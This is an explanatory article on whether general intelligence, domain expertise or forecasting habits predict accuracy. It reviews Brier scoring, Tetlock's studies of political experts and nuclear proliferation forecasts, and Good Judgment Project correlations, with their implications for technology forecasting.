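# Does intelligence or domain expertise predict accuracy in technology forecasting?

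## How forecasting accuracy, intelligence and expertise are measured

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, when, and at what cost. Governments use these forecasts to plan power grids and fund research, and companies use them to decide what to build. People who want a forecast usually choose between asking someone very intelligent, someone who works in the field, and someone with a good record of forecasting other things. Researchers have compared these groups mostly on questions about world politics, where the answers are known within months, and much less often on technology.

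Intelligence, expertise and practice are hard to separate as predictors of accuracy because they overlap. Bright people probably become specialists more often than others, and people who enjoy forecasting practise it more and read more news. If a panel of battery chemists predicted battery prices well, the cause might be their knowledge of chemistry, their general reasoning, or the hours they spent on the task. Researchers can either measure ability, knowledge and habits in the same people and estimate how much each adds to accuracy after controlling for the others, or put identical questions to different groups and compare the scores.

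Neither design is common. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a literature review by a small research consultancy, found surprisingly few studies that compared experts with generalists, and the reviewers had doubts about the analysis in several of them. A specialist, or domain expert, is someone who works or publishes in the field in question, whatever their forecasting record. A generalist has no special training in that field, so an oncologist is a specialist on cancer drugs but a generalist on the price of oil.

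### Scoring a forecast

Brier proposed the standard measure of accuracy for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), while working at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Brier's original version adds the squared differences for every possible answer, so scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 2. If a forecaster puts 75% on an event and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² for "yes" plus (0 − 0.25)² for "no", or 0.125. Many later studies count only the "yes" half, which gives a 0 to 1 scale and a score of 0.0625 for the same forecast. A 50% forecast always scores 0.5 on the 0 to 2 scale and 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, so a reader who confuses the two can mistake a mediocre score for an excellent one.

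Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. On the 0 to 2 scale, a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Squaring also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.42, while reporting 90% to look decisive gives a worse expected score of 0.50.

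Skill can be separated from luck only by averaging a forecaster's scores over many questions, because one unlikely event can make good forecasters score badly. In 2011, forecasters estimated the probability that government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, roughly the past frequency of such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams trained in probability averaged 1.44 on the 0 to 2 scale, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

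When forecasters choose which questions to answer, those who pick easy ones will have better average scores. Researchers therefore standardise scores within each question by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered it and dividing by the spread. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who scores 0.60 on a question where others averaged 0.90 then ranks above one who scores 0.05 where others averaged 0.02. Standardised scores only compare forecasters with their peers, so they don't show whether any of them did better than chance.

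### Calibration and simple baselines

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In the same tournament, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open came true only about 70% of the time, and those made in the last fifth about 90% of the time. These forecasters were overconfident at the top of the scale, mostly because they did not revise their forecasts.

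Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated but differ in accuracy. If 20 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.32 on the 0 to 2 scale. A second forecaster gives 80% to twenty of the events, of which sixteen happen, and 5% to the other eighty, of which four happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores a better 0.14 because of higher resolution, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. If specialist knowledge helps at all, it should mainly improve resolution.

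Scores also need a benchmark, and the weakest is chance. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues calculated that giving every answer to a question equal probability would have scored 0.53 in their data on the 0 to 2 scale, slightly worse than a coin flip because some questions had more than two answers. Their average participant scored 0.30, equivalent to assigning a probability of about 61% to every event that happened.

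Comparing forecasts with simple baselines is a tougher test. These baselines are mechanical forecasts that need no insight. One assumes no change, and the other continues the recent trend. For a component that costs $100 and has been getting 10% cheaper each year, the no-change baseline for next year is $100 and the trend baseline is $90. If the price turns out to be $91, an engineer who predicted $97 has beaten the no-change baseline but done worse than the trend baseline. Many technological quantities change steadily for years, so the trend is often the baseline that matters in technology forecasting.

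### Testing ability and knowledge

Cognitive ability here means general reasoning skill as measured by tests. Forecasting researchers have mostly used three kinds of test, including Raven's matrices and numeracy tests. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a grid of abstract shapes with one piece missing and picks the piece that completes the pattern. This requires no vocabulary and little schooling. Numeracy tests consist of simple problems with percentages and probabilities.

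The third is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced as a three-question measure of the ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind. In a question from a later version, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Two thirds of people say the hammer costs $30, and 26% give the correct answer, $15. Some psychologists suspected that the test measured only maths ability, so Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, brought sceptics and defenders together to check. They gave 4,407 people both the reflection test and a conventional maths test of similar difficulty. The maths test better predicted numeracy, and the reflection test better predicted everything else they measured, including performance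 on trick questions with no maths in them. The two tests still overlap heavily, so a forecasting study that uses only the reflection test measures some maths ability as well as reflection.

Knowledge is easier to mismeasure, because researchers often use credentials as a proxy for it. A doctorate or job title shows that someone once studied a field or now works in it, whereas a knowledge test measures what they currently know about the relevant topics. Mellers and colleagues used true-or-false tests of current affairs, with items such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had formally settled their border dispute. Credentials mislead most when people forecast outside their field. In the discussion under the Arb review, one commenter pointed out that an intelligence analyst in a forecasting competition might be an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. Counting that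 forecast as expert opinion would understate how well experts forecast in their own field.

### Habits, and the people known as superforecasters

Forecasting habits include starting from base rates (how often events of that kind have happened before), taking time over a question, and revising forecasts often. Some of these habits can be measured from website records. Mellers and colleagues counted how many forecasts each person made per question, 1.58 on average, and measured how long people looked at a question before answering.

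Whether someone starts from a base rate is harder to observe than how often they update, because it happens in their head. Researchers can instead teach the habit to a randomly chosen group and compare that group's accuracy with everyone else's. Random assignment also rules out alternative explanations that a count of updates can't. If people who update often are also more accurate, updating may have helped them, or a keen interest in the subject may have led them both to update more and to forecast better.

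Superforecasters are people whom researchers picked for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The first came from the Good Judgment Project, an academic team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. After the first year, the team put its sixty best performers, the top 2%, into five elite groups of twelve. Superforecasters earned the title mostly on political and economic questions that stayed open for about three months, so their record is not direct evidence of how well they can forecast technology in 2040. The typical superforecaster also has high ability, a lot of practice and strong colleagues, so when superforecasters beat specialists, it is unclear which of these advantages was responsible.

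### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence on individuals consists of correlation coefficients, which measure how closely two measurements move together on a scale from −1 to 1. Zero means no straight-line relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts, so a negative correlation between reasoning test scores and Brier scores means that people who do better on the test tend to forecast better.

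Correlations in this field tend to look small. If test scores and forecasting accuracy both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.2, the higher scorer of two people drawn at random will be the better forecaster about 56% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, this rises to two-thirds of the time.

Range restriction can make a correlation look weaker than it is in the whole population. It occurs when everybody in a sample is already high on the trait. Height, for example, has less to do with success among professional basketball players than it would in the general population, because most short people have already been screened out. Suppose a reasoning test correlates 0.4 with accuracy in the whole population. In a sample whose test scores spread half as widely, the correlation would be about 0.21. The tournament volunteers were a restricted sample, or close to one. They all had a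 bachelor's degree, they averaged 8.56 out of 12 on a short form of Raven's matrices against 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and they scored level with MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test. A high average doesn't guarantee a narrow spread, so these figures are evidence of range restriction but don't show how large it was. Similarly, differences in expertise will seem to matter little in a panel made up only of specialists.

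The other is measurement error. A short test captures some luck along with the trait, which weakens its correlation with other measures. Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between their reflection and maths tests, which rose to 0.88 once they corrected for this. A test's consistency is expressed as a reliability between 0 and 1. In the tournament data, reliability was 0.71 for Raven's matrices, 0.53 and 0.64 for the two knowledge tests, and 0.11 for numeracy, a test so easy that at least 86% of people got each of its three questions right. If reasoning and knowledge each had a true correlation of 0.4 with accuracy, the observed correlation would be about 0.32 for Raven's and about 0.27 for the less reliable knowledge test. A small gap between two observed correlations may therefore reflect only the quality of the tests.

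### Why a group's median needs another group's median

An aggregate forecast is the median or average of many people's forecasts. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) cites the usual definition of the wisdom of crowds, that the average estimate tends to beat the average individual. This happens because errors in opposite directions cancel. If three people put 90%, 60% and 30% on an event that happens, their Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale are 0.02, 0.32 and 0.98, which average 0.44. The average of their forecasts, 60%, scores better, at 0.32.

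A study that compares the median forecast of one group with the individual forecasts of another favours the first group, even if the two groups are identical. The method of combining forecasts also matters. Technicalities and colleagues found that the often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information, by about 30% came from comparing the Good Judgment Project's best statistical formula with the analysts' prediction market, where people trade contracts and the price serves as the probability. The formula combined forecasts from superforecasters and thousands of ordinary forecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100%. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of their forecasts did notably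 worse. Much of the 30% difference therefore came from the formula, and the comparison did not measure superforecasters alone.

### What sets technology questions apart

Nearly all these tools were developed around questions that resolve quickly. The tournament data of Mellers and colleagues cover 199 questions over two years, each open for 109 days on average. The typical participant tried 121 of them and received scores throughout. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein have argued that skill develops only where the environment is stable enough to learn from and people can practise, as the tournament's participants did extensively.

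Most technology forecasts take years to check. For example, it may take until 2040 to learn whether a fusion plant will sell electricity to a grid by then. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts waits a decade to see how the first batch went, and by then the technology has changed. Researchers therefore cannot identify the top 2% of twenty-year forecasters the way the Good Judgment Project picked its sixty top forecasters. Instead, they use substitutes, such as old predictions that have since come due, or prices and performance figures that arrive every year. Many of these forecasts are bare numbers or dates with no probability attached, so the Brier score does not apply and researchers judge them mainly by comparison with a simple baseline.

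The relative importance of ability and knowledge may also depend on the field. A well-read amateur can follow an election, but some technical questions are hard even to understand without training. Technicalities and colleagues suspected that expertise could help more in a field like machine learning than in politics, and suggested recruiting competent practitioners who like forecasting instead of generalists. They were 40% confident in that idea.

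## Tetlock's long study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years, starting in the mid-1980s. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*, which became the standard citation for the claim that experts can't predict, although his findings were narrower than that claim.

The participants, who answered anonymously, were 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others whose work involved some forecasting. *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound's introduction to an online debate on the subject, says they made about 28,000 predictions, while *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio report, says they made more than 82,000. The figures probably differ because each question asked for three probabilities, which could be counted as one prediction or three.

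According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and another whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Someone who knows nothing can give each outcome a one-third probability, which always scores 0.67 on the 0 to 2 Brier scale. Tetlock called this random guessing the "chimp strategy".

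### Specialists against everyone else

Tetlock asked the experts about subjects both inside and outside their own fields. This helps to separate knowledge from intelligence, because a Russia specialist who forecasts Canadian elections loses the specialist knowledge but keeps the reasoning ability. The experts' accuracy hardly dropped outside their fields, though it should have dropped sharply if knowledge mattered a great deal. Looking back on the book, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts struggled to beat "trespassers" from other fields. The experts also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Statistical models beat them by a wider margin.

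Tetlock gave some of the questions to psychology undergraduates at Berkeley. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on the economics site Econlib (2007) that they scored far below the experts and also below random guessing. Berkeley students are bright by most standards, so this suggests that intelligence doesn't make up for knowing very little about a subject. The evidence is weak, since the students were also younger and less experienced than the experts.

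Forecasters can do worse than chance by being confident and wrong too often. A forecaster who puts 80% on one of three outcomes and 10% on each of the others scores 0.06 when the favourite happens and 1.46 when it doesn't, where lower is better. That forecaster has to pick the right favourite about 57% of the time to match someone who gives each outcome a one-third chance.

The experts were also overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. An expert with that record who splits the remaining 10% evenly between the other two outcomes would score about 0.53 on average, still better than guessing. Saying 70% instead would have lowered the average to about 0.47.

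Tetlock's explanation was that additional knowledge soon stops improving accuracy. In a sentence quoted on the Bayesian Investor blog, he wrote that "beyond a stark minimum", expertise in world politics produces more overconfidence than accuracy. The minimum was roughly what an attentive reader of a good newspaper would know. The students probably knew less than that, and a specialist on one region knew more than that about most other regions.

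The book provides less evidence on whether the more intelligent experts forecast more accurately. Nearly all of them had postgraduate training, so their narrow range of intelligence probably hid some of its effect on accuracy.

### Hedgehogs, foxes and television

The experts' knowledge and credentials barely predicted their accuracy, but their style of thinking did. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the Greek poet Archilochus. Hedgehogs explain events with a single large idea, such as free markets, socialism or environmental collapse. Foxes draw on several ideas, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. He classified the experts using a questionnaire about how they thought rather than what they believed, so a hedgehog could be on the left or the right.

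Foxes significantly outperformed hedgehogs, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that hedgehogs predicted change too often, which makes forecasts less accurate in politics, where most things stay the same over a year or two. They did worst on long-range questions in their own fields. Knowing more seems to have given them more material to defend their big idea.

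Everyone in the study had to give numbers, so the foxes couldn't have looked accurate just by being vague. A commenter under Caplan's post complained that foxes only look accurate because they qualify everything they say, which is a partly fair criticism of newspaper columns. Part of the foxes' advantage in the study may still have been caution, because cautious numbers tend to improve calibration. The Good Judgment Project later measured a related trait, open-mindedness, and found only a modest correlation with accuracy.

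The experts who appeared most in the media tended to forecast worse. In the Wharton interview, Tetlock explains that producers choose guests for confidence and a good story, which favors hedgehogs. An expert who firmly predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia will be invited over one who thinks the status quo will probably continue but sees risks on both sides, even though the more cautious expert will usually be the better forecaster. Journalists probably choose technology experts in a similar way, since a prediction that everything will change in five years makes a better headline than a trend line. Tetlock didn't test this, but it's a reason not to take a technologist's fame as a sign of accuracy.

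### Were the questions too hard?

Caplan (Econlib, 2005) admired Tetlock's book but thought it undersold experts. He pointed to a rule in the appendix that questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test, which excluded those that specialists thought had obvious answers. Caplan argued that the book therefore showed that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not that they are wrong about the things on which they agree.

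He later added that the answer format was too easy for random guessers, because Tetlock had already done some of the experts' work by dividing the possibilities into three sensible ranges. Without those ranges, a random guesser might predict economic growth of a million per cent, which no economist would do.

This objection matters for technology, where specialists agree on a lot that outsiders don't know. Any engineer would reject a car that uses water as its only fuel, because water is what hydrogen leaves when it burns, but a layperson might invest in one. A question-writer who consulted engineers would drop a question about such a car as silly, so the comparison would leave out some of engineers' most useful knowledge.

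Caplan's objection is stronger for some of Tetlock's comparisons than for others. Restoring the easy questions would widen the gap between experts and the public. It would help specialists less against other professionals, who know many of the same easy answers, and would help experts little against extrapolation, which also gets most easy questions right. Collins argues in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that extrapolation is the baseline that should worry experts, but partly excuses them because they had nothing at stake in the survey and probably answered off the top of their heads.

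Tetlock accepted much of the criticism. During the 2016 referendum campaign on British membership of the European Union, the politician Michael Gove cited the book as grounds for doubting the experts who opposed leaving. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" and said that ignoring experts completely is dangerous even though they may be wrong. He and his colleagues now argue that a fair test needs to avoid questions that are impossibly hard, such as who will be US president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Pakistan or Iceland was more likely in 1997 to test a nuclear weapon.

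### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock had also collected some much longer-range forecasts, mostly as a side project, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions on whether particular borders would change or regions would secede.

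Tetlock and colleagues chose these two subjects because they change slowly. Three of the countries became declared nuclear powers in the period, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including those on Sudan, and on Russia and Ukraine. The specialists were people who described themselves as such. In 1997 this meant having written on the subject, and 11 of the 34 qualified on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders. The researchers scored everyone on the 0 to 1 Brier scale:

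| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: always "no change" | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

In forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists only matched a prediction of "no change" at five years, when there was almost nothing to predict. At 10 and 25 years they beat both that prediction and the other forecasters. Their calibration was about the same as everyone else's, and their advantage came almost entirely from better resolution. In the cases where a country did declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years, specialists had given that outcome an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% for the others. Specialists also raised fewer false alarms.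 When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference. Both groups beat the baselines by similar margins, and both got much worse at 25 years.

The nuclear result is encouraging for specialists but rests on little data. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country, survey year and time horizon as independent, but only ten of them ended in a declaration, and three countries account for all ten. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country. Their scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, which turned many small probabilities into zero.

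The specialists' lead might also have been luck, since history could have gone differently. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had built a nuclear bomb. The specialists' lead grew slightly, because they had put the chance of this within 25 years at 52%, compared with 46% for the others. When the researchers also assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired nuclear weapons, the lead shrank but remained.

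### Why nuclear weapons and not borders?

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), their reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues discuss an explanation by the political scientist Daniel Treisman. He thinks expertise helps most when a process has moderate "causal regularity", because amateurs can also see the pattern when causes are very regular, and nobody can when they are very irregular.

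Nuclear weapons fall in the middle of this range. A government needs nuclear material, engineers, money and years of work, and it has to want a bomb enough to put up with sanctions or military strikes. One forecaster in 1997 reasoned that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred most of them, and that those forces would fail in India, Pakistan and North Korea. Most of the specialists seem to have shared this view, but the other forecasters did not.

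Borders can change through war, negotiation, a referendum or the collapse of a state, and each case depends on local details. Someone who studies secession in general doesn't usually know the politics of Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Canada. The border specialists may therefore have been generalists on most of the countries they judged, which would bias the comparison against expertise.

Tetlock's evidence on nuclear weapons is the closest his study comes to technology forecasting. It suggests that specialists should have an advantage where progress depends on a few slow steps that people in the field understand. A nuclear engineer knows how long it takes to license a reactor, make its pressure vessel and train its operators, and can rule out some opening dates that seem plausible to an outsider. The engineer has much less of an advantage in predicting whether voters will turn against nuclear power.

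The nuclear result applies better to forecasting the spread of an existing technology than to forecasting a breakthrough. By 1997 the atomic bomb was more than fifty years old, several countries had already shown which steps were necessary, and the forecasters only had to judge who would acquire it. For a technology that doesn't exist yet, specialists may not know which step will be hardest, and some steps may turn out to be unnecessary.

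Generalists may also be able to gain much of the specialists' advantage. Tetlock and colleagues think that answering a few questions could reproduce most of the specialists' nuclear forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, and whether alliances could reassure it or pressure or aid could make it stop. They propose giving non-specialists a checklist of this kind in a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049, to see whether it creates "instant experts".

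### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions under pressure without being able to say how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the cues an expert can see are reliably linked to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those links. They warned that an expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether these conditions hold.

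Chess meets both conditions, since positions recur and a bad move soon loses a piece. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting at the other extreme, where there is essentially no regularity to learn. Tetlock's border questions fit that description fairly well, but his nuclear questions don't. The nuclear specialists can't have learned from feedback on earlier 25-year forecasts, because hardly anyone had made such forecasts and scored them. They probably relied on knowing the causes, which they could have learned from history and from watching weapons programmes succeed or fail.

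In technology forecasting, whether the first condition holds depends on the question. The cost of a mass-produced component often follows a steady trend, but there is little history from which to predict the date of a scientific breakthrough. The second condition is usually missing. Engineers find out quickly whether a design works, which makes them good judges of designs, but they get very little feedback on whether a date they gave ten years ago was right. Even when the date arrives, the forecast may be impossible to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to assess or depended on information that was no longer available. A forecast that "robots will be common in homes by 2020" is hard to score unless someone has specified what counts as a robot and how many homes are enough.

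Forecasters can create some of this feedback by making short-range predictions with clear answers and tracking their accuracy. They should probably make predictions about the subject they care about, because Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that training in calibration carries over only modestly from one subject to another. A battery engineer would learn more from forecasting next year's battery prices than next month's elections.

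## The Good Judgment Project: ability, knowledge and habits compared

Tetlock's long study left open how much intelligence matters, because nearly everyone in it was highly educated. He returned to the question in the Good Judgment Project, working with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others. The team tested participants' reasoning and political knowledge, tracked their working habits, and scored their forecasts on a common set of questions.

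The US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored the tournament and ran it from 2011 to 2015, after a National Academy of Sciences report urged intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their forecasts. Five university teams competed. IARPA wrote the questions, so the researchers couldn't choose subjects that suited their forecasters. The questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the first three months of 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt by the end of November 2011.

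Mellers and colleagues analysed the first two years. They recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and gave each about two hours of tests before forecasting began. The analysis covers 743 of the 1,593 people who started: those who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Together they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. About five in six were men, and 64% had some postgraduate training. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second however well they did, so the only reward for accuracy was a place on the leaderboard.

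In the first year the researchers randomly assigned people to a type of training and a way of working. Forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning, learned to build scenarios, or had no training. They worked alone, worked alone but could see others' forecasts, or joined teams of about 15 who shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. Probability training and teamwork looked most effective, so in the second year the researchers kept only those two, along with the untrained and solo groups for comparison. They left the superforecasters' elite teams out of the analysis, though including them didn't change the results.

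The researchers could assign only training and teamwork at random, so the results for traits and habits are associations.

### What went with accuracy

Some people were consistently better forecasters than others. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had answered about 15 questions each on average. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy for the rest of the two years. People who did well on questions about one region also tended to do well on other regions, and those who did well on short questions tended to do well on long ones.

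The table gives the correlation of each measure with standardised Brier scores. A negative number means that people who scored higher on that measure tended to be more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with standardised Brier score |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | −0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, original three questions | −0.15 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, four further questions | −0.14 |
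| Numeracy | −0.09 |
| Ability tests combined into one factor | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge tests combined into one factor | −0.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Updating (forecasts made per question) | −0.49 |
| Number of questions tried | 0.07 |

Ability and political knowledge predicted accuracy equally well. Scores on Raven's matrices, a test of ability, correlated only 0.05 and 0.08 with the two knowledge tests, so the effects of ability and knowledge are easier to separate here than in most groups of professionals. Both still predicted accuracy in a regression that also included open-mindedness, training and teamwork, with standardised coefficients of −0.18 for ability and −0.15 for knowledge.

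Open-mindedness mattered less. The researchers measured it by asking people how willing they were to consider evidence against their own views. Tetlock's distinction between hedgehogs and foxes, which they reduced to a single question, didn't significantly predict accuracy.

Each of these links is modest. Of two randomly chosen forecasters, the one with the higher Raven's score will be more accurate about 57% of the time, and the one who updates more will be more accurate about 66% of the time.

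The researchers also tested how well combinations of the measures predicted accuracy. They used the multiple correlation, which is the correlation between accuracy and the best weighted mixture of several predictors. Its square is the share of the variation in accuracy between people that the mixture accounts for. The three traits (ability, knowledge and open-mindedness) had a multiple correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about 10% of the variation. The figure was 0.34 (12%) for training and teamwork, 0.54 (29%) for updating and deliberation time, and 0.64 (41%) for all seven predictors together.

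Adding traits to a model that already contained working conditions and habits still raised the multiple correlation from 0.58 to 0.64. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers fitted the weights to the same data they were predicting. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed each of the tournament's four years separately and accounted for only 10 to 20% of the differences in accuracy. They didn't include teamwork, knowledge tests or deliberation time, which probably explains part of the gap.

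### How ability and knowledge work through updating

If ability leads people to update more, comparing −0.49 for updating with −0.23 for Raven's overstates the importance of habits relative to ability. Mellers and colleagues therefore fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions in which one quality can affect accuracy both directly and by changing another quality.

In their model, ability increases updating (coefficient 0.34), and updating lowers Brier scores (−0.35). Multiplying the two gives ability an indirect effect of −0.12. Its direct effect is −0.24, so updating accounts for about a third of its total effect. Knowledge has an indirect effect of about −0.11 and a direct effect of −0.16, so updating accounts for about two fifths of its total effect. Teamwork lowers Brier scores partly by increasing updating and partly by lengthening deliberation. Training and open-mindedness have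 only direct effects.

This makes sense for the kind of question IARPA asked. Suppose the question is whether a prime minister will resign by June. A forecaster who follows the country's politics will notice when a coalition partner leaves the government and understand that this makes resignation more likely. Someone who knows less may see the same headline and not change their forecast.

The model can't show that causation runs in this direction. Mellers and colleagues point out that knowledgeable and intelligent people may enjoy forecasting more and therefore do more of it. Engagement could also increase knowledge, because engaged forecasters may read more.

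### Is updating a skill?

Updating predicts accuracy partly for a reason unrelated to talent, which is that forecasts get easier as the deadline approaches. Suppose two people both give 60% to an event that happens, and one of them raises the forecast to 90% two months later. On the 0 to 2 scale, the first person scores 0.32. The second scores 0.32 and then 0.02, which averages 0.17. The difference comes entirely from the second person forecasting again when more was known.

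Mellers and colleagues checked for this by refitting the model to each person's first forecast on a question. The effect of updating disappeared, while the effects of the other predictors stayed strong. When they used only last forecasts, the effect of updating grew. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were therefore no better than their ability, knowledge, training and teamwork would suggest, and their extra accuracy came from revising those forecasts.

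Updating forecasts is still useful. A government that wants to know about a possible coup would rather have someone who checks the news every week than someone equally intelligent who forecasts once. But how often people update is less useful for choosing whom to trust on a question that needs an answer today. The results for first forecasts are a better guide for that choice, and in those results ability and knowledge are again among the main predictors of accuracy.

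The comparison also favours updating because the website recorded every forecast exactly, whereas a short test of abstract puzzles measures reasoning ability with considerable error.

### Did practice wear away the advantage of ability?

The tournament also let Mellers and colleagues test an old argument about expertise. Some psychologists think high intelligence is necessary to become very good at something difficult. Others think that above a moderate level of intelligence, practice matters more. If practice makes up for differences in ability, the link between test scores and accuracy should weaken as people gain experience.

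The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50, and the result was similar when the researchers compared the first and last 30 or 40. They took this as some support for the idea that practice narrows the gap between forecasters with high and low scores, although two years of part-time forecasting is far less than the 10,000 hours that expertise researchers often mention.

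There are other possible explanations. The last 50 questions may have depended more on following the news than on reasoning. More of the forecasters also had teammates by then, because the researchers had moved some who had worked alone into teams, where weak reasoners could rely on stronger ones.

The four-year data also count against the practice explanation. Chang and colleagues found that Raven's predicted accuracy in the first two years but hardly at all in the third and fourth. In the fourth year, though, about nine in ten of the forecasters in their comparison were newcomers who had not had much chance to practise. Scores on the Berlin Numeracy Test, a harder test than the one in the earlier analysis, predicted accuracy about equally well in all four years. So did a combined ability score. (In their discussion Chang and colleagues describe numeracy as not predictive, but their own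 results show it as significant every year.)

Experience alone didn't seem to help much either. In the second year, untrained forecasters who had already taken part for a year averaged 0.39 on the 0 to 2 scale, the same as untrained newcomers. It seems more likely that the Raven's test became less useful than it does that ability in general stopped mattering.

### Correcting for imperfect tests and a select sample

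Measurement error probably makes the correlation of 0.23 between Raven's scores and accuracy too low. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Raven's had a reliability of 0.71 and the Brier scores 0.88:

0.23 ÷ √(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.23 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.29

This estimates how strongly the two would correlate if the researchers could measure both without error. The change is modest. The higher scorer of two randomly chosen forecasters would be more accurate about 59% of the time instead of 57%.

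The same correction raises the correlations for the knowledge tests a little more, from 0.18 and 0.20 to about 0.26 and 0.27, because those tests were less reliable. This nearly eliminates the small lead that Raven's had over them.

Correcting for range restriction would raise the correlations further, since the volunteers scored like MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test. If the spread of ability in the general population is *k* times the spread in the sample, and *r* is the correlation in the sample, the correlation in the population is about *rk* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*k*² − 1)). A sample correlation of 0.29 becomes about 0.35 if the population's spread is 25% wider, and about 0.52 if it is twice as wide.

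The lower figure is probably closer for Raven's, because the volunteers' scores ranged from 0 to 12 with a standard deviation of 2.43, which isn't an especially narrow spread. On the reflection test, they averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the original questions and 3.37 out of 4 on the later ones, so many must have had perfect or nearly perfect scores. The test can't distinguish between people who get everything right, which may be why it predicted accuracy less well than Raven's.

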